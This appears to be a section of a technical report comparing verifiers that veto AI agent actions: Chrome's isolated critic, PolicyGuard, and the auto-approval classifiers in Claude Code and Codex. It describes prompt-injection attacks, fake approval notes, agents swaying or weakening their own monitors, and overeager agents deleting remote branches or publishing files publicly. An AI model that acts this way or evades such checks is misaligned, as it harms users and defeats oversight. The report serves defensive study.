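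The panel picked a side on 18.7 per cent of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in the dataset. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent. The prompt included three worked examples ending in "conflicting" and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to "refutes", which should have kept these rates low. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the newer models picked a side on 59 to 64 per cent of the claims.

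Two of the newer models had often noticed the conflict. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, without mentioning a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed that it did and quoted both sides on 29 of the 44 claims where it had earlier picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's checks on whether this question reliably measured recognition of the conflict.

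In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly picked a side, a judge that hadn't picked one was outvoted by the majority. A rule that returns "conflicting" if any judge does would nearly halve these errors, but it also lowers accuracy on claims where the evidence points one way.

The panel's confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to withhold. It averaged 90 per cent when the panel wrongly picked a side and 93 per cent when it was right to pick one, so no threshold could separate the two cases well. Chow's rule requires a probability that falls when the evidence is mixed, but the judges' stated confidence barely fell.

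In Xu's remedy, the judges propose a verdict and a separate controller decides whether to release it. First, another model splits the claim into parts and labels the evidence on each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If any part has mixed evidence, the controller changes a verdict of "supports" or "refutes" to "conflicting". It then withholds any remaining "supports" or "refutes" verdict if the judges' average confidence is below a threshold. The application can send a withheld case to a person, search for more evidence or give no answer.

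| Rule | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority vote, at least 90% confident | 10.7% | 65% |
| Controller, at least 85% confident | 8.7% | 64% |
| Controller, at least 90% confident | 6.0% | 56% |

The controller makes the fewest errors on conflicting claims, but each reduction in those errors (second column) comes with lower accuracy in the third column. Its advantage over the confidence threshold alone is small enough to be chance and disappears at some settings. Xu presents the controller as an illustration of the principle, not a solution. The model that splits the claims flagged mixed evidence in only 13 of the 28 cases where the panel wrongly picked a side, and it wrongly flagged 21 of 100 one-sided claims. In one case, the evidence clearly supported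 a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, but the controller changed the verdict to "conflicting" because of a minor detail.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims under the same written instructions, one found three that should stay "conflicting" and the other found two, with none in common. A controller that withholds every conflicting case needs a definition of conflict that people can apply consistently, and Xu's reviewers didn't yet have one.

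## A veto over single actions in Chrome and in PolicyGuard

A wrong answer does harm only when somebody relies on it, but an agent that sends emails or cancels bookings can do harm as soon as it acts. A verifier can prevent this by ruling on each action before it happens. Google's Chrome browser and PolicyGuard, a research system for customer service agents, both give a verifier this veto. Chrome's verifier never sees the web page the agent is working on, while PolicyGuard's reads the whole conversation and the results of the agent's lookups.

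### From Chrome's planner to the browser

Auto browse is a Chrome feature in which Google's Gemini model carries out tasks on websites. Google launched it in January for paying users in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, had already described how a second model, the User Alignment Critic, would check each action:

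1. The planner, which is the main Gemini model, reads the user's request and the page, and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's stated goal.
3. If the critic approves, the browser performs the action.
4. If the critic vetoes it, the planner receives feedback and has to make a new plan.
5. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

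Suppose a user asks for a plain T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains hidden instructions for the agent to open the user's webmail and forward the latest message. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The planner reads the review and may follow the hidden instructions. The critic receives only the shopping request and the proposal to open a mail site, so it should veto the proposal.

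After a veto, the planner may still have the malicious review in its context and try again. If the critic stopped 90 per cent of hijacked actions and judged each attempt independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 27 per cent over three attempts and 65 per cent over ten. The chances would be lower if the attempts resembled each other, but a limit on attempts clearly matters. Parker gives no number for such a limit, and describes the planner, the model under attack, as handing control back.

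### Why the critic does not read the page

A critic that read the review could be manipulated by it too. Google tries to prevent this by keeping web content away from the critic, so that an attacker who controls a page can influence only one of the two models. The design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, in which a model with authority never reads untrusted text, and on CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind.

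The verifier's isolation is a reason to let it overrule the planner even if it is less accurate on ordinary pages, because the planner's usual accuracy is irrelevant once it has been hijacked.

Parker claims slightly less than complete isolation. The critic sees no "unfiltered" web content, but it may see filtered content. A page cannot poison it "directly", but might do so indirectly through the planner. Google doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label, the critic reads text the website wrote, but without the label it may be unable to tell "Add to cart" from "Buy now".

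Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. But some approvals depend on what is on the page. If a restaurant takes bookings through another company's website, the planner's input includes the link, while the critic might receive only a proposal to visit a seemingly unrelated site and could veto a good action.

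The critic can also approve a bad action that fits the task. If the user wants the best-reviewed kettle and a seller has posted false reviews, adding that seller's kettle to the cart looks right to a critic that can't read the reviews. *SPIDES* (2026), which describes a design that keeps untrusted content from the browser agent itself until the agent asks for it, includes such attacks in its tests as "data injection". The attacker supplies false data that the task depends on, without giving any instructions.

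*Prismata* (2026) applies the same kind of isolation earlier. Its policy model reads the task but no page content, and selects the kinds of content the agent will need. If the task is to cancel a subscription, it can exclude customer reviews, marketplace listings and advertisements. Ordinary code then removes them before the agent reads the page. This could stop the attack on the T-shirt buyer before the agent made a bad proposal, but it wouldn't help the kettle buyer, who needs the reviews.

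### Fixed limits and user confirmations

Google surrounds the critic with other checks, some of which use no model:

| Check | What decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive sites, such as banks | A fixed list | Chrome asks the user before going there |
| Web addresses written by the model | A fixed rule | Chrome allows only known, public addresses |
| Sites new to the task | A variant of the critic, also isolated from web content | Chrome allows or refuses the visit |
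| Hidden instructions in a page | A classifier that reads the page | Chrome stops actions based on that content |
| Signing in with a saved password | The user | The planner never receives the password |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Fixed and model-based checks, then the user | The user confirms or completes the step |

The check on new sites limits the damage if the critic wrongly approves an action. In the full design, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. A hijacked planner then can't send data to an arbitrary site. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only the second set.

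User confirmation also covers some of what is missing from the critic's input. The critic may get the same input for the click that places an order whether the cart holds one shirt or three, but the user can check the cart. This works only if Chrome reliably asks for confirmation. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker wrote more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause", and Google's help page for users, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. It also warns that Gemini may ask users to take over steps it could do itself. Google holds users responsible for the agent's actions and tells them that the safeguards don't replace their own monitoring.

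The same verdict can have different effects depending on a setting. Chromium's *actor features* (2025), a file in the open-source code behind Chrome, declares switches for the check on new sites. One determines whether Chrome asks a server to validate the visit or asks the user. Another turns on a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome requests the server's verdict but only logs it. A separate switch for sensitive sites determines whether Chrome asks the user or cancels the visit. The file doesn't show which settings Chrome's users have.

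### No published error rates for the critic

Google has not published the critic's recall or false rejection rate. Berschadski repeated in August that the critic vetoes hijacked actions but gave no figures. In November, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described a closed test environment with thousands of simulated websites, where engineers can plant hidden instructions in text, images or accessibility labels at any step of a task. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that the system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as by hand. These figures don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

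Google almost certainly has some of the missing figures, because Parker says engineers use the attack success rate to judge changes to Chrome. An overall rate wouldn't isolate the critic's contribution, since an attack may also fail because the planner ignores the injection or another check catches it. To measure the critic's recall, Google would have to count how many hijacked actions reached the critic and how many of those it vetoed. Running the same tasks without the planted instructions would give the false rejection rate.

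### How PolicyGuard checks a call

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports its error counts, though for a different problem. It assumes that the user and the agent are usually honest, but that the agent may skip a step required by company policy. For example, an airline's agent might book a flight without offering insurance or asking the customer to confirm the details.

PolicyGuard intervenes only when the agent calls a tool that changes data. For the airline, this means booking or cancelling a reservation, changing its flights, passengers or baggage, or issuing a compensation certificate. It does not check lookups or promises to customers, such as telling someone that a refund is coming.

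For each such call, the verifier receives the proposed call, the company's policy, a checklist for that tool and the message history, with very long messages shortened. It marks each checklist item as MET or NOT MET, then returns PASS or BLOCK. If it returns BLOCK, it also writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing, for instance that it must offer insurance and get the customer's confirmation. The controller returns this message to the agent as an error instead of executing the call, and the agent can try again after fixing the problem.

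A language model generates the checklist from the policy, and the verifier treats the checklist as advice. An item marked NOT MET doesn't force a BLOCK if the full policy doesn't require that item in the circumstances. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text and made every item compulsory, the verifier blocked 60.1 per cent of calls, up from 44.1 per cent, and the agent completed fewer legitimate changes.

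### Results on airline tasks

Kang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should make a change and follow the procedure. Each agent attempted every task four times, with a verifier that used the same model as the agent. The table counts the tasks in which the agent succeeded all four times. ToolGuard, the main competing method, checks tool calls with ordinary code that has no access to the conversation.

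| Agent and check | All tasks (50) | Refusals (24) | Changes (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 alone | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 with ToolGuard | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ToolGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PolicyGuard | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ToolGuard | 22 | 19 | 3 |
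| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PolicyGuard | 30 | 24 | 6 |

With PolicyGuard, every agent handled all 24 refusals correctly in all four attempts. The improvement across the three agents is statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), and nearly all of it comes from refusals.

Counting only tasks that succeed in all four attempts measures consistency, but a customer usually makes a request once. Averaged over single attempts, GPT 5.4 improved from 64 to 71 per cent and Sonnet from 81.5 to 84.5, but Gemini fell from 70 to 69.5. Gemini's refusals became perfect, so the published figures imply that its success at making changes fell from at least 48 per cent of attempts to 41 per cent. Kang and colleagues state that PolicyGuard doesn't reduce success on these tasks, but for Gemini that is true only when all four attempts must succeed.

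The gains outside the airline tasks were small. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added one successful task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecoms.

Kang and colleagues also returned each pending call to GPT 5.4 for a second look, with the same policy and checklist but no separate verifier. It then succeeded on 25 airline tasks, compared with 23 alone and 29 with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard's verifier was the same model, so its advantage didn't come from greater ability. It may have come from judging the call in a separate prompt or from the program enforcing the verdict, but the comparison can't distinguish between them.

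A cheaper verifier kept about half the gain. When GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4, 26 tasks succeeded, including 22 of the 24 refusals, compared with 29 tasks under the full verifier. The total cost fell by about 13 per cent. The full verifier had added about one cent and 13 seconds to an average conversation, and the smaller one added less than half a second.

### Blocks that were mistaken

PolicyGuard blocked 44 per cent of GPT 5.4's calls, 37 per cent of Sonnet's and 58 per cent of Gemini's, while ToolGuard blocked 71 to 79 per cent. Most of PolicyGuard's blocks were on tasks that required a change (95 out of 109 for GPT 5.4), but these weren't all mistakes, since the agent may have tried to make the correct booking change before the customer agreed to it. Kang and colleagues labelled calls by type of task rather than individually, so the false rejection rate remains unknown.

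The PolicyGuard paper examines some individual cases. In one, a customer told Gemini's agent, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The verifier blocked the call because the answer wasn't the single word "yes". In another, it required the agent to formally offer insurance that the customer had already declined. Gemini alone completed each task in all four attempts, but with PolicyGuard it completed the first only once and the second twice.

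The second mistake came from the checklist. Kang and colleagues compared the checklist with the airline's policy and found that 5 of its 48 items required something the policy didn't, and 2 of those had no basis in the policy at all. The checklist also gave the wrong free baggage allowance and left out the rule against changing cabin class after part of a trip.

A mistaken block does less damage if the agent can satisfy the objection. For example, an unnecessary question delays the customer, but the booking can still go through. ToolGuard's fixed error messages made recovery harder, and conversations grew by 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as with PolicyGuard.

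### What the verifier needs to read

Of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. No check that sees only the proposed call can enforce these. Kang and colleagues express the limit mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given everything that came before it. A guard that knows the whole history and states this probability has an expected squared error of E[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The best possible guard that sees only the call has an error of:

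E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | call)]

The second term measures how much *p* varies between histories that end in the same call. If half the customers confirmed a booking and half didn't, with otherwise identical calls, *p* is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. A guard with the full history makes no errors, while the best answer for a guard that sees only the call is "50 per cent" every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A better model wouldn't help, because the information isn't in its input. The same limit applies to Chrome's critic whenever its verdict should depend on something written on the page.

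Kang and colleagues tested this by removing the conversation from the verifier's input but keeping the tool calls and their results. The version they used, which had no checklist, completed 26 per cent of attempts at legitimate changes with the conversation and none of 104 attempts without it. It still did very well on refusals, but so would any verifier that blocks everything.

This result doesn't count against Chrome's design, because the test removed the customer's words and kept the lookup results, while Google shows its critic the user's goal but not the web pages. A critic checking a shopping task can be useful without reading the reviews if it knows what the user asked for.

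### How the verifier can be misled

A verifier that reads everything can be misled by false statements from the model it checks. PolicyGuard passed two calls that it should have blocked on refusal tasks, out of 37 across the three agents. In one, it accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card could cover a fare difference of $192, and in the other, the false claim that a certain flight existed. The airline's booking system rejected both calls, so no harm followed.

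Some coding tools avoid this by hiding the agent's explanations from the verifier. PolicyGuard can't do that completely, because it has to check whether the agent offered insurance. Kang and colleagues suggest making the verifier cite a lookup result for each fact, or letting it run its own lookups.

They also tried to mislead it, using GPT 5.4 and the 24 refusal tasks. In one test, the customer claimed that a supervisor called Mark had already approved the request. In another, the customer claimed that the required steps had taken place earlier in the conversation. In a third, they inserted a note into the lookup results saying that an administrator had approved the account in advance.

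| Refusal tasks handled correctly all four times | No attack | Supervisor's approval | Steps already done | Note in lookup results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 alone | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard | 24 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

PolicyGuard was no longer perfect, but it was still better than no verifier. It is instructed to trust lookup results over customers' claims, which helps with the first two attacks but could make the third more dangerous. With the inserted note, a forbidden call got past it in 2 of 96 attempts, compared with 11 of 96 without a verifier, and the note caused neither of the two. But each attack was a single fixed message that nobody had adapted to fool this verifier. An attacker who could try a thousand variants a day, as Google's engineers can, might find one that misled both the agent and the verifier.

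How much a verifier should read therefore depends on the errors it has to stop. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposed actions, 50 are ordinary mistakes and 10 come from a hijacked agent. A verifier that reads everything might stop 45 of the mistakes but only 4 of the hijacked actions, because the text that hijacked the agent also fools the verifier. An isolated verifier might stop 15 mistakes and 9 hijacked actions. Isolation would then stop 5 more hijacked actions but let through 30 more mistakes. If we ignore the good actions that each verifier blocks, isolation is better only if a hijacked action does more than six times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

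That is likely in a browser, where anyone can write a page and the user may have logged in to a bank. It is less likely for an airline agent, which reads mostly the company's own records and typically errs by skipping a question. The two designs can also be combined. Chrome already pairs its isolated critic with a classifier that reads the page, and either can stop an action. PolicyGuard's verifier could receive the customer's words in full but only specific fields from each lookup, such as a balance or a flight number, which would keep out the note about the administrator.

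## Approval of risky actions in Claude Code and Codex

PolicyGuard's verifier rules on calls to a few booking tools, but a coding agent can run almost any command on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at first required the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

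Both companies now let a second model decide instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March and has since made it the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Like Chrome's critic, each can veto individual actions.

### The two systems side by side

The table follows Anthropic's documentation as of November and OpenAI's *Auto-review* as of May. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer around the start of August, so some details in the last column may have changed. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

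| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the verifier | Shell commands, network access and most other actions that no fixed rule has settled | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the verifier receives | The user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, without the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results, and the exact request, without the agent's hidden reasoning |
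| Effect of a denial | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets a reason, usually the name of a rule | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets a reason and an order not to seek the same result another way |
| Repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user approves actions by hand | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |
| Who can overrule a denial | The user, by naming the exact action, unless a hard deny applies | The user, for one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |
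| Late or missing verdict | The action doesn't run, or the user decides | The agent learns that the review timed out, and that this doesn't prove the action unsafe |
| No user present | Denied actions don't run, and the agent keeps working even past the limits | The turn still ends at the limits |

The difference in the first row has the most effect on what each verifier can prevent. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder of source code that was in the project before the session began. In Claude Code, the shell command goes to the classifier, whose default rules forbid irreversibly destroying such files. In Codex, the sandbox normally lets the agent write to the project, so the command runs without review.

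When the agent tries to reach the internet, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection unless the reviewer approves it. This is an advantage because the block doesn't depend on a model recognising that the command is dangerous. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

### How Claude Code's classifier reaches a verdict

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. It then allows most read-only actions and edits to project files, which the developer can inspect and reverse with version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, in two stages.

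In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier reviews the same material in a second stage, reasoning at length before it decides.

The second stage is meant to remove false alarms. It can lift a block but can't add one, so like Cloudflare's coordinator it can lower recall but never raise it. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5 per cent and the full pipeline blocked 0.4 per cent. But with the second stage, the classifier missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions, up from 6.6 per cent.

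In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Why the agent's prose is hidden from the classifier

Claude Code removes the agent's messages before the classifier reads the conversation. Otherwise, an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the data was certainly its own, and the classifier might treat the claim as true. PolicyGuard's verifier made this kind of mistake when it accepted its agent's false claim about a gift card.

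Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input. This protects the classifier from injected instructions, roughly as Chrome protects its critic, although a hijacked agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. Anthropic therefore accepted slightly lower recall to keep the user's messages in the input.

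*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports hiding the agent's prose, but also suggests an alternative. It found that agents' justifications influenced language models acting as approvers, consistent with an earlier study in which they led monitors to approve more actions that broke policy. The influence largely disappeared when the approver also received a summary that ordinary code built from the action's effect, even though the agent's text was still visible.

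Because so much is hidden from it, the classifier can't check some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or invented it. Claude Code now supplies a few such facts itself. It runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code to it. Ordinary code collects these facts, so the agent can't misstate them.

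In most of the errors that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent, so missing facts weren't the main cause. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. Anthropic changed the classifier's instructions to try to fix this, but the harm from each change outweighed the benefit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

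### When the classifier's veto is worth its cost

The full pipeline has a recall of 0.83 and a false rejection rate of 0.004, a ratio of about 207. If a released error and a mistaken block do equal harm, then by the condition derived earlier, the veto prevents more harm than it causes when more than roughly 0.5 per cent of actions are bad.

Bad actions may well be rarer than one in 200. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the classifier would block 83 bad actions and about 400 good ones out of every 100,000, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. The veto would still be worthwhile if a bad action did more than about five times as much harm as a mistaken block. That condition is easy to meet, because the agent usually only has to retry once after a mistaken block, while a company can lose days of work if its production database is deleted.

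The two rates come from different datasets, so the ratio is approximate. The false rejection rate comes from ordinary work at Anthropic. A company whose agents constantly use servers that the classifier doesn't recognise could have a much higher rate. If its false rejection rate were 2 per cent, the break-even would rise to about 2.4 per cent of actions. The recall comes from 52 actions that employees had denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

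With only 52 cases, the true share of missed actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Across that range, the break-even would stay between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, but estimates of how many dangerous actions will get through would vary widely. The figures also date from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code now sends its classifier requests to Sonnet 5 by default.

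Based on the same numbers, removing the second stage would raise recall to about 93 per cent, but the classifier would block one good action in 12. If one action in 1,000 were bad, removing the stage would be an improvement only if a bad action did at least about 780 times as much harm as a mistaken block. Some actions are that harmful, but developers interrupted that often would probably switch the classifier off.

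### What Codex's reviewer catches

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates Codex's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 run inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. The agent continues by a safer path after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

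The researchers measured recall mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. It denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2 per cent across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the remaining cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

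The reviewer also caught 96.1 per cent of the runs in the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test of monitors for agents. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it, which is easier than stopping every bad action.

OpenAI gives no false rejection rate, but the published figures put an upper limit on it. In a sample of real requests from March, the reviewer denied 0.9 per cent. Some of those denials were presumably right, so it can't have wrongly denied much more than 0.9 per cent of good requests. The ratio of recall to false rejection rate is therefore at least about 100. If wrongly denying a good request is as harmful as approving a bad one, the share of reviewed requests that must be bad for the veto to do more good than harm is at most about 1 per cent.

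OpenAI measured 90.3 per cent recall on invented overeager actions and Anthropic measured 83 per cent on real ones, so the figures don't show that Codex has the better verifier. Anthropic's classifier did better than 83 per cent on invented cases of another kind, missing 5.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts to send data outside the company.

Codex's recall also applies only to requests to act outside the sandbox. If half of all harmful actions took place inside it, the reviewer would stop only about 45 per cent of the total. The sandbox would limit the damage from those inside it, but an agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

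### What happens after a denial

An agent can usually continue after a denial. In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of denials.

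Letting the agent continue after a block makes false alarms tolerable. At a false rejection rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of at least one mistaken block. Few people would leave an agent running overnight if each mistaken block ended the session.

Both programs also tell the agent not to work around the denial, but only the block on the particular action is binding, as in OpenAI's Guardrails library. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

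The limits on denials are meant to stop an agent that keeps trying. If attempts are independent, as the calculation for Chrome's critic also assumed, an agent with 20 attempts would get at least one dangerous action past Claude Code's classifier 98 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, but a limit of 20 is still generous.

Mistaken blocks tend to cluster, so a lower limit could interrupt careful users often. If the blocks were spread evenly, it would affect these users little, because an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to accumulate 20 of them. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the systems the user's company runs, and the remedy is to list the trusted ones in the classifier's settings. Users can't change the limits.

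In March, a Claude Code run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now the latest denied action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight job, but the change also removes the only cap on the number of dangerous actions an unattended agent can propose. Claude Code can run an operator's own code after each denial, so an operator could add code that counts denials and stops the run.

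### Late and missing verdicts

Claude Code generally fails closed. If the classifier is unavailable or its answer is unreadable, the action doesn't run. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request and the program can't shorten it, the user decides in an interactive session, and the action doesn't run in an unattended one. If another program alters a command after the server reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the altered command because the verdict applied to the original.

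Anthropic's servers now perform the check for many sessions. According to Anthropic's list of error messages, Claude Code stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and an unattended run ends with an error. An unattended run continues, however, when the verifier repeatedly rejects actions.

Anthropic makes an exception for reports from subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task. The classifier reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, but with a warning. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent gets the report with a note to verify the work. Failing open is easier to defend here because reading a report changes nothing, and the main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks.

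Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that confused the two might abandon a good plan because of a slow server. OpenAI's documentation doesn't state whether the agent may ask again or whether repeated timeouts end the turn.

### The order of authority

Auto mode ranks the instructions of administrators, users and the agent. Anthropic's configuration guide gives this order:

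1. Deny rules block an action before the classifier runs. Ask rules send it to the user, even in auto mode.
2. Hard denies, which are part of the classifier's instructions, block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside parties.
3. Soft denies block an action unless a written exception or the user's explicit instruction permits it. Force-pushes and production deployments are in this group.

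To lift a soft deny, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one. Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the review is over.

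A restriction stated in the conversation is weaker than a deny rule. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Auto mode gives great weight to the user's explicit instructions. *Ajar* (2026) found that it allowed every tested tool call when the user's message contained the instruction to make that call. This is mostly what Anthropic intends, but it means auto mode offers little protection to users who unknowingly ask for something dangerous.

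The ranking also depends on correctly identifying who gave an instruction. When the main agent assigns work to a subagent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. A classifier given only the subagent's conversation would treat the whole task as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, while it's still clear that the main agent chose it.

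A developer can write an exception that overrides the organisation's soft denies, so administrators who want a firm boundary need a hard deny or a deny rule. A hard deny is absolute only in auto mode, because a user can still switch to manual approval or run the command personally.

In Codex, the user's power to overrule the reviewer is narrower. The user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one for a single retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which is told that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action. For other actions, the reviewer gives more weight to the user's authorisation. In its internal use, OpenAI (2026) lets the reviewer approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

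An organisation's policy for the reviewer takes precedence over a user's. Administrators can also stop users from leaving the sandbox. OpenAI does this internally by permitting only the two sandboxed modes, so employees can't bypass a denial by switching to Full Access, the mode without a sandbox or approvals.

A verifier's precedence also depends on the primary model being unable to change the verifier. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. Claude Code ignores auto mode rules stored in a project's settings files, because anyone who contributes to the project could otherwise add exceptions. The classifier's default rules also forbid the agent from altering its session records or using Claude Code's interface to change its own permissions. But the classifier enforces those rules and can miss violations. A separate setting avoids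 this weakness by making the program itself block the agent's editing tools from changing Claude Code's settings files.

### Comparison with human approval

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

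The testers also caught very little that auto mode's classifier missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5 per cent of its misses. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

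The study compares auto mode with inattentive people, and it may exaggerate their inattention. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test concerned approvals. Anthropic also does not report a false rejection rate from the study. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions the classifier missed were often ambiguous. A careful developer who remembers what they intended might do better on those.

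In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The company still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

Its data from real use are consistent with the study but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the flagging system may also have selected different kinds of session from each group.

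Other evidence makes it plausible that people approve requests without reading them. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests for single actions but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently can review an agent's work when the question is worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users had rules allowing every command that began with "python", and such a rule permits almost anything.

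*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

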